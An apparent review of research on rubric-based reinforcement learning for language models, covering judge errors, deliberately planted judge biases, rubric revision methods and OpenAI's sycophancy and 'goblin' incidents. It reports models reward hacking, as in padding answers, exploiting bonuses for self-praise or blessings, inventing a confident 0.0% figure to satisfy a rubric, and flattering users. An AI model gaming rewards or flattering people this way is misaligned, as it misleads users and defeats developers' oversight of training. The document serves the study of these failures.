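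In all four runs, the gap closely followed the checkers' score, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. GPT-4o-mini's score could not be used to detect the decline, because it kept rising until the end of the run or very close to it. But stopping on time helped only a little. In the medical runs judged by GPT-4o-mini, stopping when the gap was narrowest reduced the checkers' score by at most 0.13%, while stopping when the judge's own score peaked reduced it by between 0.45% and 1.81%.

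The signal also can't reveal a bad rubric. Under gpt-oss-120b, the gap kept narrowing until the end of training, even though the checkers preferred the original model's answers when they judged without the rubric. The gap narrowed because the model was getting closer to what the rubric rewarded, including padding.

In a control measurement, the team showed the untrained model the medical criteria, and the checkers gave its answers 0.75 out of 1. Without the criteria it scored 0.25, and training with the weak judge raised this to 0.38 at best. The model could already meet most of the criteria when it saw them. Much of the training therefore went into learning to guess which points a rubric would list.

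### Planting a bias in the judge

Scale's team had to work out afterwards which verdicts were wrong, whereas Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a known error to the reward in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They added a bonus of 0.5 to the judge's ordinary score whenever an answer had a chosen feature. The four features were particular words, phrases that bless the user, self-praise and a fixed format. They trained Qwen3-4B on two sets of prompts, one for following instructions and one from HealthBench, with one feature per run.

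The model exploited the bonus in six of the eight runs. The total reward kept rising while the ordinary score stalled or fell. In the other two runs, the model probably produced the rewarded feature too rarely to learn to exploit it.

| Rewarded feature | Prompts | Odds ratio early in training | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blessings | HealthBench | 1.02 | 68 |
| Particular words | HealthBench | 0.91 | 91 |
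| Particular words | Instructions | 1.09 | 116 |
| Fixed format | Instructions | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | 0.57 | 460 |
| Self-praise | Instructions | 0.53 | 478 |

An odds ratio above 1 means that good answers had the feature more often than bad ones during the first 60 steps. Features with a low ratio took much longer to become common, so a short trial run would have missed the self-praise. Training on the ordinary score may have worked against these features at first. There were only six runs, but the ordering by ratio was nearly perfect, and it held when the team changed the size of the bonus.

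Once hacking had begun, the fixed format spread more slowly than the other features the judge liked because the small model struggled to produce it. Before training, the model produced the format only 66% of the time when asked for it directly, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

The planted biases also did lasting damage. On IFBench, a test of instruction following, the untrained model scored 31.7 and the model trained without a bonus scored 33.3, while the models trained with a bonus scored between 23.7 and 27.3. On HealthBench, training without a bonus raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4. The models trained with bonuses for words and blessings kept little of that gain, and the one trained with a bonus for self-praise fell to 36.1. Because only the bonus differed, this is stronger evidence than Scale's that a judge's bias causes the harm. But the bonus was large and completely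 consistent, so it should be easier to exploit than most natural biases.

Wang and colleagues also built an AI agent that reads training logs and looks for where hacking begins. They gave it the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the bonus. Its best version compared early answers with late ones and placed the start within 20 steps of the reference on average. Simpler monitors that looked at each step separately missed three of the six cases. The agent has not yet been tested on several biases at once, which it would encounter with an ordinary judge.

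### Credit for deleted content

In October, *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) tested whether a judge's credit depends on the content a criterion requires. GPT-5.5 edited 1,000 answers that had received credit during training, removing everything that met the criterion but leaving general remarks. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit for 82.0% of the criteria it had credited in the full answers, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini for 69.8%. In a control where GPT-5.5 removed general remarks and kept the required content, the two judges gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases.

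In one example, a patient with a stent asks how often to go for check-ups and whether the schedule varies by region. The criterion requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model says only that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as met. Fan and Yoon call this vacuous credit. It resembles what Scale classifies as unstated content and loose matching.

The figures may overstate how often deleting the required content fails to change a verdict. Some of the 1,000 answers may never have contained that content, in which case there was nothing to delete and the judge repeated its mistake. Those cases would still be errors by the judge, because the credit it gave would be vacuous.

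Such an error can reverse GRPO's effect on an answer. Suppose four answers receive rewards of 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4. The first is above the mean of 0.5, so training makes it more likely. If 0.3 of its reward was for something it doesn't contain, its correct reward is 0.3. That is below the corrected mean of 0.425, so training should have made it less likely.

Fan and Yoon trained Qwen3-8B on HealthBench with each of the two judges. In both runs, the training reward rose while the score from three stronger judges fell. This result is worse than in Scale's medical runs, where the checkers' scores rose at first, but each setting again had only one run.

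Their remedy has the judge score separately whether the criterion is satisfied, whether the required content is present and whether the evidence supports it. The criterion's credit is the lowest of the three scores. The full method also revises the criteria and their weights. On PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions with known answers, it beat ordinary GRPO with a fixed rubric by 6.0 to 20.4 points. But the best of the other reinforcement learning algorithms in the comparison came within 0.2 to 1.8 points of it without changing the rubric.

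### Questions the evidence can't answer

When a question has no good direct answer, a rubric that rewards directness will reward an invented one. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) collects 169 tasks that require a conclusion the supplied documents don't support. Each task has a certificate specifying what an honest answer can claim based on the evidence.

In the test, one model writes a rubric from the question and the documents without seeing the certificate. Claude Opus 5 reads the rubric and writes an answer meant to score as high as possible. Claude Haiku 4.5 scores this answer and a prepared honest one, and Opus 5 checks its own answer against the certificate. The rubric counts as exploited if Opus 5's answer violates the certificate and scores at least as high as the honest one.

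One task asks for the exact probability that ivermectin prevents certain outcomes of COVID-19, with no hedging. The documents report no trials on preventing infection and only very uncertain evidence on treating hospital patients. A rubric written by a Claude Sonnet model gave full marks on one criterion for an answer of 0.0%, on the grounds that no trials meant zero probability. It also gave 15 of its 100 points for expressing no uncertainty. The answer of 0.0% scored 100, while the honest answer, that the documents give no basis for a figure, scored 36. Moonshot's preference for decisive answers in Kimi K2 could reward the same mistake.

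Across 150 of the tasks, the share of exploited rubrics ranged from 8% for those written by Opus 5 to 26% for those written by GPT-5.4-mini. On 45 harder tasks, chosen because at least two of three earlier rubric writers had failed them, the range was 36% to 98%. Rubrics based on the certificates were never exploited on those 45. The final check used the same certificates, which partly guaranteed that result, but the result still shows that a rubric can handle these tasks if its writer knows what the evidence allows. Telling three of the models to reward faithful use of the evidence lowered their exploitation rates from 36% to 22%, from 42% to 36%, and from 67% to 49%.

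These rates don't predict how often a model would learn to be dishonest in training. Claude Opus 5 could read the rubric and was trying to exploit it, while a model in training has to discover by trial and error which answers score well. The rates also depend heavily on the model that checks the answers. Qin and colleagues kept the same 45 rubrics, answers and scores and changed only the checker. Opus 5 found exploitation in 33.3% of cases, Gemini 3.8 Flash in 66.7% and GPT-5.6 in 75.6%. The two stricter checkers flagged all 15 cases that Opus 5 had flagged, but all three relied on the same certificates, so a mistake in a certificate could lead all three to the same wrong result.

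## Online rubrics, DR Tulu and Rubric Dropout: changing the criteria during training

A rubric that works well for a model's early answers may work poorly for its later ones. Once every answer meets a criterion, that criterion no longer helps GRPO distinguish between them. Meanwhile, the model may develop faults that no criterion covers. Scale AI's 2026 experiment showed how much answers can worsen when training continues on a fixed rubric. Several teams have therefore tried changing the criteria during training, or making them more demanding before it starts.

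*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of what a fixed rubric misses. A user asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric gives nine points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. One answer adds that this reaction is specific to carbon dioxide. Another adds an irrelevant detail about how calcium carbonate behaves in acid. Both get full marks, although the researchers consider the first addition useful and the second a distraction. But sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky, so a new criterion based on the first addition would reward a mistake.

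### Finding new criteria by comparing answers

The method that Rezaei and colleagues developed at Scale AI adds criteria each time a prompt comes up in training:

1. The current model and a reference model each write eight answers. The reference is either the model before training or the model from the previous training step.
2. OpenAI's o3-mini reads one answer from each model, along with the existing rubric, and lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover.
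3. It turns these differences into new criteria and gives each a positive weight relative to the existing ones. Its instructions tell it to look for signs of reward hacking and to use only what it finds in the two answers.
4. After eight such comparisons, a further prompt merges duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria.
5. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, scores the current model's answers on the old and new criteria together, and GRPO updates the model.

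The team also gives a mathematical argument for adding criteria. They treat the true reward as a weighted sum of all the criteria that matter, only some of which are in the rubric. The error in each training update is then at most the total weight of the missing criteria times a factor that depends on the model. Adding a missing criterion lowers this limit. But the proof assumes that the criteria already in the rubric are correct and that the judge applies them accurately, so it doesn't cover the case where a bad criterion is added.

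Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,500 general prompts with human-written rubrics. The second column below shows the score on separate prompts whose rubrics contained only human-written criteria.

| Reward | Human-written test rubrics | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 55.4 | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 |
| Fixed human rubric | 61.0 | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 |
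| Plus criteria from single answers | 62.9 | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 |
| Plus criteria from pairs (original model) | 62.7 | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 |
| Plus criteria from pairs (previous step) | 63.2 | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 |

The fixed rubric raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 16 points but did not raise the length-adjusted rate, so longer answers probably explain most of that gain. Adding criteria from pairs raised the adjusted rate by 2.4 to 3.5 points over the fixed rubric, which is a more believable measure of the improvement than the unadjusted gain of about 8 points. In a separate run on expert science questions, the method raised accuracy on GPQA-Diamond from 36.2% with the fixed rubric to at most 38.1%, a difference of about four questions.

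The choice of reference model made little difference. Two versions of a model one training step apart are almost identical, so the method's benefit probably comes mainly from contrasting two answers, whichever version wrote them.

The new criteria most often concerned reproducible reasoning, practical feasibility and attempts to game the rubric. Others covered clear organisation, causal explanations, evidence or honest treatment of uncertainty. One criterion requires an answer to avoid "over-specification and over-enumeration", faults that a list of required facts encourages.

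The added criteria can be uneven in quality, as with a chemistry prompt about making a compound from glyoxal. The human rubric had 20 criteria, and o3-mini added 13. One sensible addition required the answer not to switch languages partway through. Another required glyoxal as the starting material, which the human rubric already did. The new criteria also required a concise answer that still covered reaction monitoring, purification, an economic analysis and advice on scaling up. Several combined three or four requirements in one sentence, and judges often give credit for such criteria when an answer meets only some of the requirements.

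### DR Tulu: criteria grounded in sources

The criteria writer in Scale's method can't look anything up. This is a serious limitation for research questions, where a good criterion may depend on a paper the writer has never seen. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained a research agent with criteria based on retrieved sources. The agent, an 8-billion-parameter model, searches the web and scientific papers, then writes a long answer with citations.

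Before training, a program runs a search on each question, and GPT-4.1 uses the results to write initial criteria that stay in the rubric throughout. During training, GPT-4.1 reads all the agent's answers to a question, including the searches used to produce them, and proposes a few more criteria. Some reward strengths or newly found facts, while others penalise faults such as copying passages word for word to make the citations look accurate.

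To stop this list from growing, the program removes any added criterion on which all the answers got the same score. It then ranks the remaining additions by the standard deviation of their scores and keeps a fixed number of the highest-ranked. A criterion that half the answers meet has a standard deviation of 0.5, the highest possible. In a group of eight, a criterion that only one answer fails has a standard deviation of 0.33. The ranking therefore favours criteria that split the group evenly, whether or not they matter much. A criterion that catches a rare but dangerous mistake could be dropped in favour of one about presentation.

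Basing the criteria on sources made them more specific. Shao and colleagues counted the criteria that stated what an answer should say rather than just naming a topic. These made up 22% of the criteria GPT-4.1 wrote from memory, 56% of the initial search-based criteria and 52% of those added during training. In a short comparison of fixed rubrics, the average benchmark score was 56.7 with search-based criteria, 55.6 with criteria written from memory and 54.8 with one general rubric.

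The final agent did well for its size. The first column of figures below averages scores on four tests of long answers. The second leaves out the one on scientific literature, which also grades citations, because the earlier open agents gave no citations and scored zero on that part.

| System | All four tests | Without the literature test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with search tools | 31.9 | 23.5 |
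| DR Tulu after fine-tuning | 53.9 | 48.5 |
| DR Tulu after reinforcement learning | 65.6 | 58.0 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch (30 billion parameters) | 50.0 | 51.2 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 64.9 | 60.0 |

Without the literature test, DR Tulu's lead over Tongyi shrinks from 15.6 points to 6.8, and DR Tulu falls slightly behind OpenAI's system of the time. DR Tulu cost less than a fifth of a cent per question to run, about a thousandth of the cost of OpenAI's system.

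Reinforcement learning raised the average score by nearly 12 points, but changing the criteria contributed only a small part of this gain. When the team trained with the initial search-based criteria alone, the score was at most 2 points lower, though the gap was still widening as training went on.

In an experiment with one prompt, a request for a survey paper, some answers contained Python code, a known tendency of Qwen models. GPT-4.1 added negative criteria against irrelevant code, and the code became rarer. Few people would think to include such criteria in a rubric for a survey paper. However, the fixed rubric used for comparison had only one criterion, so it was a weak baseline.

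### Telling excellent answers from good ones

Scale AI researchers had already looked at which of a rubric's errors do most harm. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, start from a standard result about reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the original model. In the ideal solution, the probability of each answer is proportional to

original probability × e^(reward ÷ β)

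where a smaller β means a weaker penalty. The exponential makes the highest rewards count for far more than the rest. Suppose the original model's rewards are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and β is 0.1. After training, 63% of the model's answers come from what was the top tenth by reward and less than 0.01% from the bottom tenth. Putting the bottom tenth in the wrong order therefore makes almost no difference. If the reward puts the best half of the answers in reverse order, however, stronger training brings the model closer and closer to a merely average answer.

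Zhang and colleagues conclude that a rubric mainly needs to rank the very best answers correctly. This holds for errors that reorder answers of similar quality. A trick that lifts a bad answer to the top of the ranking is at least as harmful, but their analysis leaves out many such tricks because it assumes that answers of equal quality always get equal rewards.

Their method revises the rubric before training. It collects answers from strong models, scores them and gives the top two to GPT-4.1, which rewrites the rubric to distinguish between them. It then repeats the process with the new rubric. In one example, two answers correctly diagnose a dangerous blood clot behind a girl's eye, and both score 18 out of 20. GPT-4.1 adds, among other things, a criterion requiring an urgent scan to confirm the diagnosis. The answers then score 25 and 22 out of 27.

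The team trained Qwen3-8B-Base on medical questions with rubrics from different stages of this process. GPT-4.1 compared the trained models' answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model.

| Rubric | Win rate (%) | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 21.7 | 30.0 |
| Revised with one pair from a weaker model | 22.4 | 29.1 |
| Revised with one pair from a strong model | 26.5 | 31.6 |
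| Revised with four pairs from a strong model | 31.4 | 33.5 |
| Revised with four pairs from 16 varied models | 34.4 | 35.1 |

GPT-4.1 also wrote the rubrics, so the win rates partly measure how well responses match its preferences. Physicians wrote the HealthBench criteria, so those scores are more independent, and they rise in nearly the same order as the win rates.

Even the final rubrics were poor at ranking strong answers. On pairs of answers from Qwen3-8B, the original rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1's preference 40.3% of the time and the final ones 47.9%, with ties counted as errors. In longer runs, performance eventually declined with both sets of rubrics, but much later with the final ones.

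### Removing criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout*, another Scale AI project, ignores a random share of a prompt's criteria at each training step, without changing the rubric's wording. It usually drops 30% or 50% of the criteria but always keeps at least three. It scores all the answers in a GRPO group on the same subset so that their scores are comparable. Tests use the full rubric.

On average, an answer's lead over its group shrinks in proportion to the share of criteria removed, and GRPO's division by the spread largely cancels that effect. But removing criteria at random also makes the lead vary, especially when it depends on a single criterion. Suppose two answers are each 4 points above their group's average. Answer A gets its whole lead from one heavily weighted criterion, while answer B is a point ahead on each of four. If each criterion has a 50% chance of staying, both leads average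 2 points. But A's lead is either 4 or 0, with a standard deviation of 2, while B's has a standard deviation of 1. A trick that satisfies a single criterion therefore gets a less reliable reward than a broad improvement. The team presents this as motivation for the method, not as an established explanation of the results.

It trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on RubricHub rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then scored their answers to HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult medical conversations, and ResearchQA, a test of research questions. These are the models' average scores late in training, from steps 400 to 600.

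| Test | Model size | Full rubric | About 30% removed | About 50% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard | 8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| HealthBench-Hard | 4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| HealthBench-Hard | 1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| ResearchQA | 8B | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| ResearchQA | 4B | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| ResearchQA | 1.7B | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The largest gains are 3 points on HealthBench-Hard and 7 on ResearchQA. The HealthBench-Hard gain is doubtful because the team trained the 4-billion-parameter medical model twice with half the criteria removed, and the second run scored 23.1, no better than training with the full rubric. The ResearchQA results are more convincing because both levels of dropout helped at all three model sizes, although each figure comes from one run.

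Dropout mostly slows the decline after a model has reached its best score. On ResearchQA, the 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 67.5 with the full rubric and then lost 21.5 points. With half the criteria removed, it peaked at 69.8 and lost 16.4. A developer who knew when to stop training would gain much less from dropout, but finding that point requires a stronger judge or another reliable warning sign. Removing too many criteria also lowers scores. With about 60% removed, the larger medical model scored 27.7, slightly below its score with the full rubric.

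Random removal works less well when several criteria in a rubric cover the same requirement. One medical rubric has three criteria about the age after which nursemaid's elbow, a common childhood injury, becomes rare. If each has an independent 50% chance of removal, all three are removed only one time in eight. Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and removes whole groups, so this requirement is removed about half the time.

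In the main comparison, Block Dropout scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in both subjects and at all three sizes. The 2.8-point gain comes from the medical model whose second run with ordinary dropout went badly. In the earlier pair of runs, Block Dropout scored 1.1 points lower.

The team also tried giving more weight to criteria that divided the answers in a group. The larger medical model then scored 27.0, below the 28.2 it got with no intervention. This raises a concern about methods like DR Tulu's, which keep the added criteria that divide the answers most. The team suggests that the model may be learning to exploit such criteria. But DR Tulu also keeps writing new criteria, so one run with a fixed list doesn't show that its selection rule is harmful.

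### Repairing the rubric before training

Randomly removing criteria can't add one that the rubric lacks, such as brevity. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for such gaps before training starts. In their system, RubricArmor, one model writes an answer designed to get full marks despite a serious defect. If the judge gives it full marks, another model checks that the defect is real and important. A third then revises the rubric. The system accepts the revision only if the bad answer now loses credit and a reviewing model approves the new wording. The process repeats for up to seven rounds.

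In one example, an answer names Paris as the capital of France but puts it in Asia. The original rubric checks only the name of the capital, and the revised one also checks the continent.

Yang and colleagues tested how often the rubrics gave the better of two answers a higher score. RubricArmor's rubrics did so 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the method from *Chasing the Tail* and 70.1% for rubrics written directly from the prompt. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacking model only described possible defects instead of writing out the bad answers. The improvement didn't come from longer rubrics, since the average on one set of tests grew only from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria.

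The team then trained three small models and compared the results on five measures each. RubricArmor's rubrics did best in 13 of the 15 comparisons, often by small margins. With Qwen3-4B, for example, RubricArmor's length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate was 42.4%, compared with 41.9% for *Chasing the Tail*.

RubricArmor and Rubric Dropout address different weaknesses. RubricArmor can add a missing requirement and produces a finished rubric that people can read before training. But it needs many model calls per prompt, and any mistake by the model checking the defects becomes part of the rubric. Dropout needs no extra calls and makes existing shortcuts less reliable, but it may leave out a vital safety criterion at half the steps. The Rubric Dropout team suggests exempting such criteria but hasn't tested this. The methods look compatible, since a developer could repair a rubric and then train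 on random parts of it, but neither paper tries this or compares the two directly.

### Auditing a rubric that keeps changing

Developers can read and correct a fixed rubric before training, but this is much harder when a model keeps adding criteria. In Scale's expert science run, three passes through 1,864 prompts, with about eight new criteria per prompt on each pass, would produce roughly 45,000 criteria, more than the 33,554 that people had written. The reward also becomes harder to interpret, because a fall in the average score may mean that the answers got worse or that the latest criteria are harder to meet. To find out which, a developer has to score old and new answers with the same rubric.

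The added criteria can also shift the standard. In the glyoxal example, the human rubric had 51 points for good qualities and o3-mini's criteria added another 43, so nearly half the available credit came from a model. If o3-mini consistently favors elaborate answers, training will repeatedly reward them. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*, warn that even a changing rubric encourages longer reasoning, so they added a separate length penalty.

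DR Tulu's sources help keep its criteria factual, but the agent finds many of them through its own searches. If it came to prefer poor sources, it could influence the criteria GPT-4.1 uses to judge it. Shao and colleagues also tried using Qwen3-8B, the agent's starting model, to write and apply the criteria. After 1,000 steps, the agent's average score was 58.3, compared with 59.6 when OpenAI's models did this work. Self-written criteria can evidently be useful, but the copy of Qwen3-8B that wrote them stayed fixed during training. If it were updated along with the agent, the two could come to share blind spots.

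DR Tulu keeps its initial criteria throughout training, and Scale's method never removes the human-written ones. Scale tested its models on the human-written rubrics without any additions, and the scores rose, so the new criteria didn't pull the model away from what the rubric writers had asked for. This test can't detect faults that the human-written rubrics don't cover.

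## Two ChatGPT incidents: sycophancy and goblins

OpenAI has twice traced unwanted behavior in ChatGPT to its training rewards. In April 2025 the chatbot flattered its users, and from late 2025 it kept mentioning goblins. OpenAI describes its training rewards as several weighted signals but has not published them as rubrics, so outsiders can't tell whether they contained lists of criteria. The incidents are still relevant because they show weights and a subjective criterion failing in a product with hundreds of millions of users.

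### The April 2025 update

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on April 24 and 25. Users soon complained about unearned praise. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that when one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

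By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's reward signals cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow its published principles, and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed the model's memory, and included fresher data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

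This can happen without anyone changing the primary signal's weight. In an invented example, a user asks for an opinion on a poor business idea. The reward has two signals at first, and the developer then adds a third based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

| Signal | Weight | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary signal | 3 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Style | 1 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
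| Reward before the change | | 3.0 ÷ 4 = 0.75 | 2.5 ÷ 4 = 0.63 |
| Thumbs | 2 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Reward after the change | | 3.8 ÷ 6 = 0.63 | 4.3 ÷ 6 = 0.72 |

The primary signal's share of the weight falls from 75% to 50%, and the flattering answer now gets the higher reward. A signal's share of the weight only roughly indicates its influence, because training responds to differences between answers' scores. The primary signal puts the candid answer ahead by 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 points, while the thumbs signal puts the flattering one ahead by 2 × 0.5 = 1.0.

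OpenAI tests many small adjustments separately before combining them, and each of these had looked beneficial on its own. In the example, the candid answer leads by 0.5 points before the thumbs signal is added. Two changes that each favour flattery by 0.3 points would both pass when tested separately, but together they would put the flattering answer ahead by 0.1.

OpenAI's two accounts differ slightly on how new the thumbs signal was. The first and shorter one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes such feedback as a normal part of training and attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. The later one calls the thumbs data an additional reward signal. Perhaps OpenAI had already used the data in some other way. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams blamed the problem on having given too much weight to conversations that users liked.

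### When a reward increases agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out mathematically when a reward makes a model agree more often with users' false beliefs. For light training, the result is approximately

change in agreement rate = training strength × p × (1 − p) × reward gap

Here p is the share of answers that agree with the false belief before training, and the reward gap is the average reward for agreeing minus the average reward for correcting the user. If people's ratings favour agreement, the gap is positive and training makes the model agree more often. The effect is small when the model almost always corrects the mistake, because p × (1 − p) is about 0.01 when p = 1%, compared with 0.25 when p = 50%.

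Heavy training can have the opposite effect from light training because it gives more influence to the highest rewards. Suppose half of a model's answers flatter the user and half are candid. Every candid answer gets a reward of 0.6, while nine in ten flattering answers get 0.4 and the tenth gets 1.0. Flattery earns less on average, and light training reduces it from 50% of answers to 47%. Training ten times as strong raises it to 85%, because the flattering answers that get 1.0 become much more common. A short trial run could therefore be misleading.

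There's no public evidence that this reversal happened with GPT-4o. Shapira and colleagues say only that public accounts of such incidents are consistent with their explanation. They propose penalizing agreement just enough to keep it from rising above its original level.

### Why the tests looked good

OpenAI's automated tests of the new version generally looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that users in the trial preferred its responses and were more likely to return to it daily.

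The trial was a poor check on this reward because OpenAI's measures in such trials include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it had just added to training. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well on those ratings.

Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off. OpenAI says they were more worried about tone and style, and that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The article places this before the release, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its launch process, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI released the update because trial users liked it, and later called that the wrong decision.

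OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its launch process. It promised to treat problems with personality, reliability and deception as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and user trials look good. It also planned an optional early testing phase for some releases and said it would give long-term satisfaction more weight than immediate reactions.

The rollback didn't remove the problem entirely. OpenAI restored a version from late March, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, including the March one. So the April changes probably made an existing tendency worse. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, but an update that lasted only a few days can't account for all of them.

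To train GPT-5, OpenAI scored answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as another reward signal, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On a fixed test set, measured sycophancy fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In an early trial on real traffic, sycophantic answers were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. The real-traffic figures are better evidence, though OpenAI doesn't explain how it decided which answers were sycophantic.

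Reducing flattery did not settle how warm the chatbot should be. Some users found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the new version wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

### How the goblins appeared

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was too familiar. OpenAI began checking for verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked colleagues to include those words in the check. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI doesn't say how common "goblin" had been before. The increases didn't alarm the company at the time.

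The habit may have begun before GPT-5.1. Gradual changes like this are hard to date, as Wang and colleagues found when they deliberately rewarded the use of particular words. On instruction-following prompts, where some answers already used the words, their estimate of when reward hacking began ranged from training step 115 to 161, depending on the threshold. On medical prompts, it ranged only from step 91 to 95.

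Mentions rose again with GPT-5.4 in March 2026, and OpenAI found most of them in answers written with the optional "Nerdy" personality. Its system prompt called for a playful mentor who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's output but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per answer as the rest of the output.

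The system prompt alone could explain part of this difference, so OpenAI also looked at the rewards. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the answers with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

This figure counts datasets, not answers, and OpenAI doesn't report how large the advantage was. The comparison also can't show whether the word itself raised the score, because answers with goblins may have been more playful in other ways too. A direct test would remove the goblin from an answer, leave everything else unchanged and score it again. But the word could spread even if it had no effect on the score, because rewarding a whole answer makes all its words more likely, including those that merely tend to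 occur in successful answers.

Scoring each answer separately also makes this fault hard to see. As OpenAI points out, one "little goblin" can be harmless or even charming. A judge that reads only one answer can't detect that the same joke has appeared in thousands of others. Comparing word counts across training steps could have caught the rise without any judgement of taste.

### How the habit spread beyond the Nerdy setting

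OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only to answers written with the Nerdy prompt. Yet as creature words became more common in those answers during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers written without the prompt. For example, if mentions tripled from 2% to 6% with the prompt, they might rise from 0.1% to 0.3% without it. The same parameters produce both kinds of answer, so training on one can affect the other.

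Training rewarded a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers mentioned goblins, so the model began mentioning them more often. Some of its answers then became fine-tuning examples, which reinforced the habit, since examples can teach a word without any further reward for it. OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become verbal tics, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

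In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of spread by fine-tuning small models on answers that all mentioned goblins. They varied the system prompt used in training, then counted how many of the models' answers mentioned goblins under the training prompt and under other prompts. The persona figures are averages over three prompts.

| Training on goblin answers | Mentions with the persona prompts (%) | Mentions with other prompts (%) |
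|---|---|---|
| With a persona prompt only | 63.8 | 0.4 |
| With no system prompt only | 40.2 | 46.4 |
| With no system prompt, then with a persona | 72.8 | 68.0 |

A habit taught only with a persona rarely appeared without it. This may be consistent with OpenAI's finding, though it seems to conflict, because OpenAI reported a proportional increase, and even 0.4% could be a large increase for a model that had almost never mentioned goblins. Reusing the answers may also matter more than the original reward. If OpenAI put goblin answers into its general fine-tuning data without the Nerdy prompt, its training would have been closer to the last two rows. The experiment used imitation instead of reinforcement learning, and every training answer contained a goblin, so the percentages are weak evidence about ChatGPT.

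Zhao and colleagues also tested a way to keep goblin mentions from spreading to other prompts. When they trained Qwen3-4B with the generic prompt "You are a helpful assistant", goblins appeared in 39.4% of answers under other prompts. They then added a penalty for changing how the model responds with no system prompt. The penalty cut that figure to 4.5%, while mentions under the training prompt rose from 56.0% to 61.0%.

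It is less clear whether this would preserve a style learned through rewards. In a reinforcement learning experiment on coding, a similar penalty almost eliminated cheating under every prompt, including the one used in training. Developers would want cheating removed everywhere, but a developer who wants a playful personality in one setting would need it to remain there.

### Ending the habit

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and creature words became less common in GPT-5.4's answers. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured these words and filtered out training data containing them. Without the reward, training no longer encourages new creature metaphors, and the filter keeps the next model from copying old ones. However, a word filter can discard a good answer about folklore, and it only catches words someone has already noticed.

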